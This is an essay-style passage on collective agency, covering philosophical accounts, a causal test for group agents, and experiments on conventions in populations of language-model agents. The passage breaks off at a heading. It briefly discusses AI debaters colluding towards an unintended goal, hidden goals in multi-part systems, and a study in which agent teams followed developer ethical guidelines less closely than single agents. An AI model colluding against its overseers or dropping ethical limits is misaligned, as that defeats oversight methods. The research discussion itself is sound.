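A premise-based procedure and a director with the final say each give a group a central mechanism for keeping its attitudes consistent. List and Pettit's theory explains why groups so often need such a mechanism, and why a binding vote on each separate question may not be enough, but it doesn't imply that every group agent must have one. Under the theorem, no even-handed rule can guarantee consistency for every possible set of opinions, but a group whose members hold sufficiently compatible opinions may never become inconsistent. List's three conditions don't mention a central mechanism either. Having one is the dependable way for a group to meet them, and a group without one can meet them only as long as its members' interactions keep its attitudes consistent.

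Markets show how that might happen. Suppose an exchange sells contracts that pay a dollar if P is true, and others for Q and for "P and Q". P and Q each cost 67 cents, but "P and Q" costs only 20. A trader can sell one contract on P and one on Q, buy one on "P and Q", and take in 114 cents overall. She will owe at most a dollar on balance, so she makes at least 14 cents whatever happens. Traders who notice this will keep making these trades until the prices are consistent, although none of them is trying to make the market's opinions coherent.

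The market is not a counterexample to List and Pettit's theorem, because the theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments and prices express degrees of confidence. The example does show that something like beliefs can become consistent without a central body to make them so. If prices collect what scattered people know, as Hayek argued, a market may even have something like representations. But it has no obvious motivations, because its traders want different things and no state of the market determines what they should pursue together.

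Crowds usually fall further short of being agents. List doesn't count the pedestrians on a street at a given moment as an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing about where they go. Even deliberate cooperation may not make a group an agent. When workers strike or villagers provide something for common use, List still regards the individuals as the agents.

A swarm of AI agents may or may not count as a group agent. Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting goals, so they began as rivals, and their truces settled only a single dispute. That falls short of List's conditions, which require a group to have beliefs and goals that keep guiding its actions. A leaderless swarm might develop these through its messages and shared files.

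### Shared intentions

Some philosophers begin with what the members intend. Two people walking down the same street may be walking together or merely going the same way, and an observer might not be able to tell which. According to Michael Bratman, people act together when each intends that they do so, each intends that the other's intention play a part in it, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

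John Searle thinks such a combination of individual intentions isn't enough. He imagines business graduates who believe humanity benefits most when everyone pursues their own profit. If each goes off to get rich, they are not helping humanity together unless they have made a pact to help it this way, even if each knows what the others believe. Searle concludes that people who act together have "we-intentions", which exist in individual minds but are not built out of "I-intentions".

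These accounts are attractive mainly because they separate cooperation from coincidence without supposing that the group has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a possible counterexample to Searle. Many people pursuing their own projects may together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends, and they are too loosely connected to count as a group that intends it. A defender of Searle can reply that the polluters are not really acting together.

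If that reply is right, shared-intention accounts rule out the strongest claim about leaderless groups almost by definition. Such a group could have effects that nobody planned, but its members could not act together towards an end that none of them intended. List and Pettit's account is less restrictive. They usually have in mind members who deliberately set up and maintain a group agent, but the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* notes that they also allow group agents to form without a joint intention in some circumstances.

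### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from what he calls the intentional stance, regardless of how it came to behave that way. Taking this stance towards something means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, working out what it would rationally do, and predicting that it will do it. The causal-game definition of collective agency takes a similar approach.

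The best argument for the test is that people already use it on each other. They can tell that a friend wants lunch without examining his brain. Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, applies the same reasoning to his cat, who paws at his face when her food bowl is empty and meows when he opens the cabinet where he keeps her treats. Treating her as wanting food predicts her behaviour better than any other theory he has. If the test works for people and cats, it could also work for a leaderless group, whether or not a single part of the group makes its behaviour coherent.

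People ascribe beliefs and desires very freely. Huebner mentions a thermostat that "thinks" the room is colder than it is, and grass seeds that come out of the freezer "thinking" winter has ended. He also describes an experiment in which Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people animations of simple shapes moving in groups. Almost everyone described the groups as having intentions, such as blue circles trying to stop green triangles. Even a strong impression that a swarm wants something is therefore little evidence that it does.

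Dennett's test requires many useful predictions, so a passing impression is not enough. Tollefsen defends the intentional stance along these lines in a review of Huebner's book *Macrocognition*. She argues that calling a moving dot purposeful once is no more a use of the stance than swinging a golf club is a game of golf. She suspects that a serious attempt to explain a group's behaviour, such as an investigation into its legal guilt, would fail if the group had no unified perspective. If she is right, a group needs some coherence to pass the test, but that coherence could come from any source.

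List accepts successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but he thinks a group is an agent only if it really has states that play the roles of beliefs and goals. He argues separately that such states exist. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations often treat countries the same way. If the best explanations of a group's behaviour must refer to its beliefs and goals, that is a provisional reason to think they are real, just as physicists' need to refer to electromagnetic fields is a reason to believe in those fields.

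### Group minds without a controller

Bryce Huebner agrees that useful predictions aren't enough to make a group an agent, and he looks at how the group works inside. He compares it to an individual mind, which he describes as many specialised systems working fairly independently, with none in charge. The biologist Deborah Gordon similarly compares ant colonies to brains in Stanford University's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, because no single ant or neuron tells the others what to do. If a mind can arise without a central controller, the lack of one doesn't prevent a group from having a mind.

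According to Tollefsen, Huebner looks for groups whose parts each handle a particular task and pass on their results in a form that other parts can combine into something more complex. He excludes organisations that merely carry out the plans of a few powerful people, so on his view a dominant leader counts against a group mind. He also excludes behaviour that follows from simple individual rules, such as termites building a nest. Blomberg, in another review of *Macrocognition*, gives the example of traffic jams.

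Huebner also excludes groups that do nothing more sophisticated than their members can, such as the stock market. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, shares in four of its contractors fell, but only Morton Thiokol's kept falling steeply. The writer James Surowiecki took this to mean that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner replies that the traders' own judgments explain the fall. The same principle excludes List and Pettit's court. As Blomberg points out, each judge can vote on the premises and draw the conclusion, which is all the court does.

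One of Huebner's better examples is a navigation team on a US navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied in the 1980s. Near land, about five people had to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Two sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and reported the directions by telephone. A third wrote these down, and a fourth drew the lines of sight on a chart, where they crossed at the ship's position. Each step was easy, and Huebner argues that the whole team, not any one member, produced the position on the chart.

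Blomberg isn't fully convinced, because the person drawing the lines could look at the chart and see where the ship was. He thinks Huebner shows that the team is a cognitive system, but only in the modest sense that a honeybee colony is one. The example also shows that a group can think together without setting its own goals. The team's procedure combined information very well, but the navy had already decided that the team should find the ship's position.

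Huebner expects few groups to have rich beliefs and desires. He calls the honeybee colony a minimal mind whose internal states are closely tied to its immediate surroundings. Tollefsen is more hopeful about finding groups with fuller minds.

### Whether group minds explain anything

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Robert Rupert argues that we have no reason to believe in a group's mental states unless they help to explain something. Suppose people say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and the company hires Sally. Committee members voted to hire her, someone sent her a letter, and someone arranged her pay. Those people's thoughts and actions already explain her hiring, so also attributing an intention to Microsoft adds nothing to the explanation.

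He makes the same argument about animals. If one site has 80 per cent of the food and another has 20 per cent, a population will often divide itself between them in roughly those proportions. The population needs no group-level thought to reach this apparently clever solution. An individual great tit already divides its visits according to how much food it has found at each site, so a hundred birds following that strategy will produce the same pattern.

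Huebner's main reply is that this argument would eliminate individual minds too. The activity of someone's neurons could in principle explain everything she does, yet few people conclude that she has no beliefs. Rupert answers that the cases differ because people have evidence of their own thoughts through introspection, and because psychology picks out patterns that would look disordered if described neuron by neuron. An intention attributed to Microsoft, by contrast, would be added to the psychological states of its employees, which already explain what the company does.

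Sprevak and Statham (2015) dispute the idea that explanations in terms of individuals are simpler than explanations in terms of groups. They compare the two on three measures of simplicity and find that individual explanations aren't simpler on any of them. Group explanations are also useful in practice, because an economist can often predict that a firm will raise its prices when its costs rise without knowing who works there. The prediction may still hold after a complete change of staff. Rupert could accept that such explanations are convenient summaries and still deny that the firm has a mind. He allows that future research may find groups whose mental states do explain something new.

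Rupert's doubt is strongest against examples like the foraging birds, where each member's strategy easily explains the pattern. It does much less to settle whether a group can act beyond its members' understanding or control. Even if the members' individual behavior explains what the group does, none of them may know that explanation, and a group can be hard to stop even if it has no mind.

### When the group is made of machines

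List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence, running on people and institutions instead of electronics. Like electronic AI systems, they can pursue goals without being individual humans, and they can cause harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. List's example of such harm is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

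List would hold the company itself responsible, for example by targeting its assets or its permission to operate. He thinks a similar approach could work for AI. In high-stakes settings, regulators should allow autonomous AI only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency or someone else has accepted liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

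Holding a group responsible makes sense only if the group is an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own. A leaderless swarm might lack these and still do serious damage. Any responsibility would then rest with individual agents in the swarm or with the people who designed, authorised or ran it. List's paper treats harm that no agent is responsible for as similar to a natural disaster, except that a swarm's designers may have had a chance to prevent it.

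## A causal test for collective agency

People see intentions even in groups of moving circles, so they need a better way to tell whether a swarm has a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a mathematical test. Like the intentional stance, the test relies on prediction, but its predictions must also stay correct when someone changes the group's circumstances.

### Agents as systems that adapt

The test builds on the definition of an individual agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would charge a different amount if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

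In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse picks a direction, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left.

A causal model describes this with variables and arrows. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it eats. A *causal game* is a causal model that marks some variables as decisions and others as payoffs, or utilities. Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that produces it. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is its policy, such as "go right", and the one for its position is how slippery the ice is.

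An experimenter can change these mechanisms and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will head left. If the ice now sends it the wrong way three-quarters of the time, it should head away from where the cheese probably is. If the mouse adjusts correctly each time, its behavior is hard to explain as just a preference for turning right. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge would reveal much less, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

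A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected payoff, given how everything else behaves. Several agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each one's policy is a best response to the others'.

### Matching a detailed model to a simple one

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to groups using *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one that still represents causes and effects correctly. Suppose a government raises the tax on fuel, and an analyst wants to know what a delivery firm will charge. She could trace the effect of the tax through the decisions of every manager and clerk, or she could treat the firm as one agent that maximises profit, raise its costs in the model, and work out its best price. If the simpler model is a valid abstraction, both methods give the same answer.

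The general condition is:

translated outcome of the detailed model after a change = outcome of the simple model after the translated change

The changes are interventions on mechanisms. One translation turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one, and another does the same for outcomes. If the outcomes are uncertain, their probabilities must match, and if the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple model must reproduce them too. The condition must hold for every change the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything.

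On this account, a group is a collective agent if a valid simple model replaces it with a single agent that responds rationally to some utility. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to a change that someone could make in the detailed model.

### Agents that want nothing in particular

The definition has a loophole. Suppose a rock gets the same utility whatever happens. Then lying still is a best response, because nothing would be better, and the rock counts as an agent. Anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant. Assuming a constant utility never leads to a false prediction, but only because it allows every possible behaviour.

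Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when it has the same information. The rock fails because it lies still in every setting, while the mouse passes.

This only partly closes the loophole. A mouse that changed direction haphazardly whenever the ice changed would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. Calling something an agent is informative only if the proposed utility rules out some of the things it might have done.

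### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and its payoff depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor chooses an action, and its payoff is the reward the critic predicted for that action, so neither part is trying to maximise the actual reward.

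Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 20 per cent of the time and action 2 does so 70 per cent of the time. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. Action 1 then brings a reward 26 per cent of the time and action 2 does so 66 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts these figures, and the actor chooses action 2. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the figures become 74 per cent for action 1 and 34 per cent for action 2. The critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to action 1.

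A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for any probabilities, so the simple model is a strong abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had discussed a puzzle about this system. It acts to influence the state, but neither part appears to have an incentive to do so under a standard graphical method for finding incentives, which was designed for single agents. They had suggested that a model with one agent might also describe the system, and the proof explains why it does.

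Inspecting the actor and critic separately would not reveal a goal of gaining reward. That is worrying if larger AI systems can have goals that are hidden in the same way, but here the goal is expected, since engineers build actor-critic systems to maximise reward. The result also depends on an accurate critic. The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's forecasts.

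### When a shared goal is not enough

The actor and critic behave as one agent although they have different goals, but two agents with the same goal do not always behave as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two separate players can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either player would lose the point by switching alone. The abstraction therefore fails, because the detailed model has two equilibria while the simple model has only one outcome.

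It succeeds under a different idea of rationality, in which each player expects the other to adjust to its choice. Both players then choose 1. So whether the pair is a collective agent depends on how its members reason about each other, even if their goals and options stay the same. This could matter for copies of one AI model, which might have good reason to expect the others to reason as they do.

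### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses a level of pollution by vote. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, at a diminishing rate, but the world total harms them. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary between citizens.

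The researchers reduced how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and calculated the new equilibrium. They then tested whether a simple model could predict that equilibrium by treating each country as one agent with the same kind of utility as a citizen. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline was the same prediction for every example.

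They compared three voting rules:

- Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their full preferences, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. A system of payments makes honesty each citizen's best policy.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels.
- Under random dictatorship, the country picks a citizen at random and does what that person wants.

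| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when the model treats countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% smaller |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% larger |

The same citizens form countries that look like agents under VCG and median voting but not under random dictatorship. No citizen directs a country under the first two rules, so a group can pass the test without a leader, depending on its voting rule. A permanent dictator would also make a country an agent, because the country would have that person's utility. Random dictatorship fails because a different person may decide each time.

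The VCG result is the most secure because the sum of utilities of this form has the same form, which makes the country exactly an agent. The remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. For every change in citizens' preferences, the network could assign each country a new number for how much it gained from pollution. Any five pollution levels the countries chose would be the equilibrium for some set of five such numbers. The model could therefore have fitted any voting rule whose results the network could learn, whether or not the countries behaved like agents.

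*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an extreme version of this problem. If translation between models is unrestricted, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues put few limits on how changes are translated and say that any further limits should depend on the context. A fairer baseline for their simulation would be a second neural network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming that countries are agents. If it did just as well, treating countries as agents would not have improved the predictions.

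### Five countries without a world government

In the simulation, each country has a central mechanism that keeps it coherent, a binding vote. Nothing binds the five countries to one another, but their equations show whether they act as one agent.

Suppose each country is an agent with utility Aq − Bq² − DQ², where A, B and D are positive numbers that may differ between countries. Its best response satisfies A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0. Dividing by D gives the condition for maximising this quantity, where the sum runs over the five countries:

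W = Σ (Aq − Bq²)/D − Q²

In equilibrium, the countries therefore choose the same pollution levels as a single agent maximising W would, however A, B and D change. Game theorists call W a *potential*, and many games do not have one.

The five countries together pass the test without a leader or a vote, and no country has W as its goal. If D is the same everywhere, maximising W amounts to adding up the countries' benefits from pollution and subtracting the harm only once, although all five countries suffer it. If A is 2.5, B is 1 and D is 0.05 for every country, each pollutes 1 unit and has a utility of 0.25. If they maximised their combined welfare instead, each would pollute about 0.56 units and have a utility of 0.69.

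A leaderless group can behave as if it had a goal that none of its members holds, and the result can be bad for all of them. But this case is also an ordinary pollution problem, which any of the countries' economists could explain and the countries could fix by signing an enforceable treaty. A collective agent in this sense may be well within its members' understanding and joint control.

### Ruling out a collective agent

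Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result for ruling out collective agency in advance. If no member ever changes its decision rule in response to changes elsewhere in the system, the group is at most a trivial agent. Members with fixed rules can still react to what they observe, as a thermostat does to temperature.

Besides the fixed rules, the proof has two stated assumptions. The simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and translating the group's inputs into it must not lose information. For example, information is lost if ants always follow strong trails and ignore weak ones, but the simple model records only whether there is a trail. If the proportion of strong trails then rises, the colony follows trails more often and seems to have changed its rule, although no ant has.

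Because the abstraction is strong, changes to the detailed model can produce any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. The members follow the same rules under both settings, so they respond to the same information in the same way. Since the translation preserves that information, the group also responds to it in the same way.

The argument also works only if the simple model includes everything the members react to, a condition the proposition doesn't list. If a modeller leaves out the pheromone and records only the lengths of two branches and the ants' final choice, the colony may seem to adapt its policy to the lengths. If the model includes the pheromone, the same colony is a set of ants with fixed rules. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that, for individual agents, whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model.

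They also note that a fixed system may belong to a larger one that adapts. A thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained AI policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent by their definition, while the training process that produced it is. A group of such policies might therefore count as safe under the proposition until its developers retrain the policies on the group's results.

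### Testing groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework on groups of language-model agents, but have not yet done so. One possible use is in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate depends on the systems being opponents, so the judge could no longer rely on it if they acted together towards some other goal. The proposition could in principle rule this out, but only for debaters whose rules stay fixed when their incentives change.

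A swarm of AI agents is easier to experiment on than a country, because researchers can copy it, change one agent's instructions or payoffs, and run it again. But the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of agents, and no finite set of experiments can check all of them. The framework also describes agents in equilibrium, while agents that are still learning may cycle without settling. Some of Anthropic's rival Claude agents had not settled after four hours.

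Researchers have studied the behaviour of AI teams in simpler ways. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely than single agents did. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Excluding cases where an agent refused the job, the gap was still 2.27 points.

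These scores do not establish that the teams had a goal of their own. The researchers had given them the business goal, and ethical concerns may have been lost when agents divided up the work. A causal test would change what the client wanted, or the penalty for an ethical breach, and check whether a model that treats the team as one agent predicted the new proposals. Even if it did, the result would be weak evidence about leaderless groups, because the teams had managers.

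Such a test should also compare collective agency with a strong rival explanation. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports on about 10,000 simulated communities of language-model agents that exchanged opinions over several rounds. It predicts their behaviour with statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles. If a model can predict what a group will do without assuming that the group has goals, the group's predictability alone is poor evidence that it has them.

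### Other ways to measure a group's goals

Some measures do not require experiments. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming a proposed goal than by assuming random choice. Researchers can estimate the score from recorded behaviour if they have a causal model of the situation. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

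A graded score suits groups that are only roughly goal-directed. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a swarm could outscore a single agent just by making more choices. Ten agents making one two-way choice each could score up to 6.9. The measure also gives the same score to a mouse that always avoids the cheese as to one that always finds it. Other measures, such as the information-theoretic ones in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), assess how well a group is integrated but not what it is trying to achieve.

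Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or a full stomach, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. They argue that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. They add that the calculations become intractable once agents influence one another, as two mice do when each watches where the other goes.

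More experiments can partly answer the first objection. Replacing the cheese with bread would separate two of the mouse's possible goals, though finer distinctions will always remain to be tested. The choice of model is harder to avoid, as the ants and their pheromone show. Calculation is a practical problem, and simple models of groups may help, since one purpose of treating a country as an agent is to avoid calculating what every citizen will do.

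Another approach describes a group by what it seems to believe. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, studied a simulated school of fish looking for dark water. Each fish swims faster in the light and responds to its neighbours, so differences in speed carry information about the direction of the dark. Heins used these differences to calculate a single estimate of that direction for the whole school. The estimate scored 0.97 for 64 fish, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 for 256 fish, partly because the direction varied across such a large school. The estimates also became overconfident as schools grew.

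The school has no leader or binding procedure, so this is some evidence that a group can have something like beliefs without either. But the causal test would probably not count the school as a non-trivial agent, because each simulated fish follows a fixed rule. If dark water became dangerous, the fish would still slow down in it and the school would still gather there. Such descriptions can also be fragile. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) found an exact match between a group of simple agents and a single system making inferences, but the match no longer held after small changes to the agents or their interactions.

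In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask whether agents benefit from joining a larger one. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, which stand for both its expectations and its preferences. Suppose two agents each give restaurant X a probability of 90 per cent. One gives restaurants Y and Z 7 and 3 per cent respectively, and the other does the reverse. Multiplying their probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling raises X to 90.8 per cent. By the paper's measure of welfare, both agents are then slightly better off than on their own. Averaging their probabilities instead leaves X at 90 per cent and makes both slightly worse off.

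Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging is equivalent to choosing a dictator at random, which also did worst in the voting simulation. Their standard is stricter in one respect than the causal test, which ignores whether members benefit. The five polluting countries pass the causal test even though each would gain from a different joint choice.

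## Why members may not understand what the group does

The economists of the five polluting countries could work out what their countries were doing together, but members of other groups often can't. One reason is that each member sees only part of the group's work.

### A division of labour that nobody designed

On the navy navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied, each member did one small part of the work of fixing the ship's position from landmarks. The senior members understood the whole procedure, but Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, point out that nobody was aware of everything going on at any one moment.

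The procedure relied on a gyrocompass, which points to true north. Once, the gyrocompass broke down as the ship was entering harbour. The sailors could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but to get a true bearing, someone now had to add the magnetic compass heading and two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic and true north. In an invented example, a landmark 45 degrees to the right of the bow, a compass heading of 120 degrees and corrections of 2 and 14 degrees give a true bearing of 181 degrees.

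The four numbers can be added in any order, but some orders take less work. Working out three landmarks one at a time takes nine additions. The compass heading and the corrections stay the same while the ship holds its course, so adding them first reduces the work to five additions. One person can then keep the shared total while another adds the angles.

The team tried 13 orderings, according to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to Hutchins's book. After a chaotic search, it settled into a stable arrangement that might have pleased a designer. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the members thought through parts of this arrangement, but that the division of labour arose as each person adapted to their immediate task. In his view, the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

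"Discovered" is a strong word here, because the members did all the adding and, as Hutchins accepts, may have learned the new arrangement once it existed. They had no plan of it beforehand, but the evidence for even that is a single incident, which he reconstructed partly from the audio recordings he describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). It is easier to tell from recordings that nobody mentioned a plan than that nobody had one.

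The team also had leaders. A navigator and an assistant supervised the work, but apparently neither of them designed the new division of labour. Having someone in charge does not guarantee that anyone understands how the group gets its results.

### Patterns that have to be simulated

A member who could see everything might still be unable to predict what the group would do next. The philosopher Mark Bedau gave an influential account of this problem in 1997. He called a pattern weakly emergent if the only way to derive it is to simulate the system step by step.

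Cellular automata are the usual example. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

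Some rules are easy to predict. Under rule 254, a cell becomes 1 unless it and both its neighbours are 0. A row that starts with a single 1 therefore has three 1s after one step, five after two, and 2t + 1 after t steps. Anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the rows before it.

Rule 30 is barely more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour is 0, the cell becomes 1 when it or its right neighbour is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 only when it and its right neighbour are both 0. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle digits of these rows are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and this sequence looks random as the rows continue.

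Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find the result of many steps with much less work than carrying them out. He suggested that rule 30 is irreducible and that such processes are common in nature. If a group's behaviour is irreducible, even a clever member cannot find a shortcut for predicting it. An outsider with a fast computer might still simulate the group before it acts, but would need to know the members' rules and their exact starting state.

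### Unpredictable in detail, lawful in outline

People rarely need to know the value of every cell. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld divided each automaton's row into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simple rule that correctly predicted the blocks. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can and is therefore irreducible.

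In Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if one neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0. Most starting rows produce a disordered pattern. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is "full" if it contains 111. A block is full exactly when it and the blocks on either side of it were full three steps earlier, because three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier. An observer can therefore predict, without simulating the individual cells, that any stretch of full blocks will lose one block from each end every three steps.

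A simple description can be exact and still leave out most of what matters. In a random row, only one block in eight is full, and only one in 512 is full and has full blocks on both sides. After three steps nearly every block counts as "not full", and the block rule treats all of these blocks the same, despite the many patterns they contain. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no simpler version for 16 rules, including Rule 30.

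Their result still makes the unpredictability of each member a weaker reason to think that nobody can understand the group. The physicists in the baseball stadium could not have predicted which driver would brake first, but they found roughly how many cars it takes to cause a jam. A rough description of a group is useful only if it covers what someone cares about, and whether such a description exists has to be determined separately for each group.

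### Conventions among language models

Groups of AI agents are convenient for studying this because researchers can test the members alone and then let them interact. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

The researchers repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each choose one of the same ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with its partner's choices and its own score. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a larger group, so no agent had any reason to aim for a common convention. The agents in each group were copies of one model (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

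Groups of all four models came to agree on a single letter. The three newer models took about 15 rounds, with each agent playing at least once a round on average, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 agents also agreed when they could choose from all 26 letters, and in groups of 200, which took a similar number of rounds.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others, partly because individual agents had preferences. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents tended to choose A from the start, and their groups settled on it. To look for a preference that belonged only to the group, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents with no history chose between these almost evenly, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

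| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 |

The three Llama results are far too lopsided to be luck. The Claude result is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The effect also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but split 24 to 16 between F and J.

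The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their histories. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner and nearly always switched if it had not, whether the letter was Q or M. Agents began to favour M after two failures. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By their third game, agents therefore chose M slightly more often. That made M more likely to succeed in later games, and success led agents to repeat it.

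In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli writes that someone could "inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group". This is true if the inspector asks each agent only for its first choice. But a single agent's responses to different histories showed the bias, so an inspector who tried enough histories would find it. It is hard to know in advance which histories the group will produce.

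The agents' ignorance is partly a result of the experiment's design. Their prompts never mentioned a group, so they could hardly have understood a group convention. The experiment shows that a group can form a convention without its members knowing about it. It does not show what the same models would have worked out with more information.

### Overturning a convention

Next, the researchers started with groups in complete agreement and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that could get the whole group to switch.

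| Model | Group size | Agents needed to replace M | Agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents, and 16 agents out of 24 are a majority. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough, and theoretical models give thresholds of 10 to 40 per cent.

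These figures are a poor guide to which model is easiest to sway. The Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and the researchers ran that test only three times, compared with ten for the others. For the other models, the group also had to change within 30 rounds. Comparisons within a model are more reliable. For all three Llama models, M was harder to dislodge than Q, so the preference that had helped a convention to form also made it harder to replace.

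An ordinary agent was unlikely to predict such a change. It could not identify its partners, so a few failed games could mean either that it had met one committed agent several times or that the whole group was switching. An observer who knew the number of committed agents and the threshold for that model could tell the difference.

### Larger groups can be easier to predict

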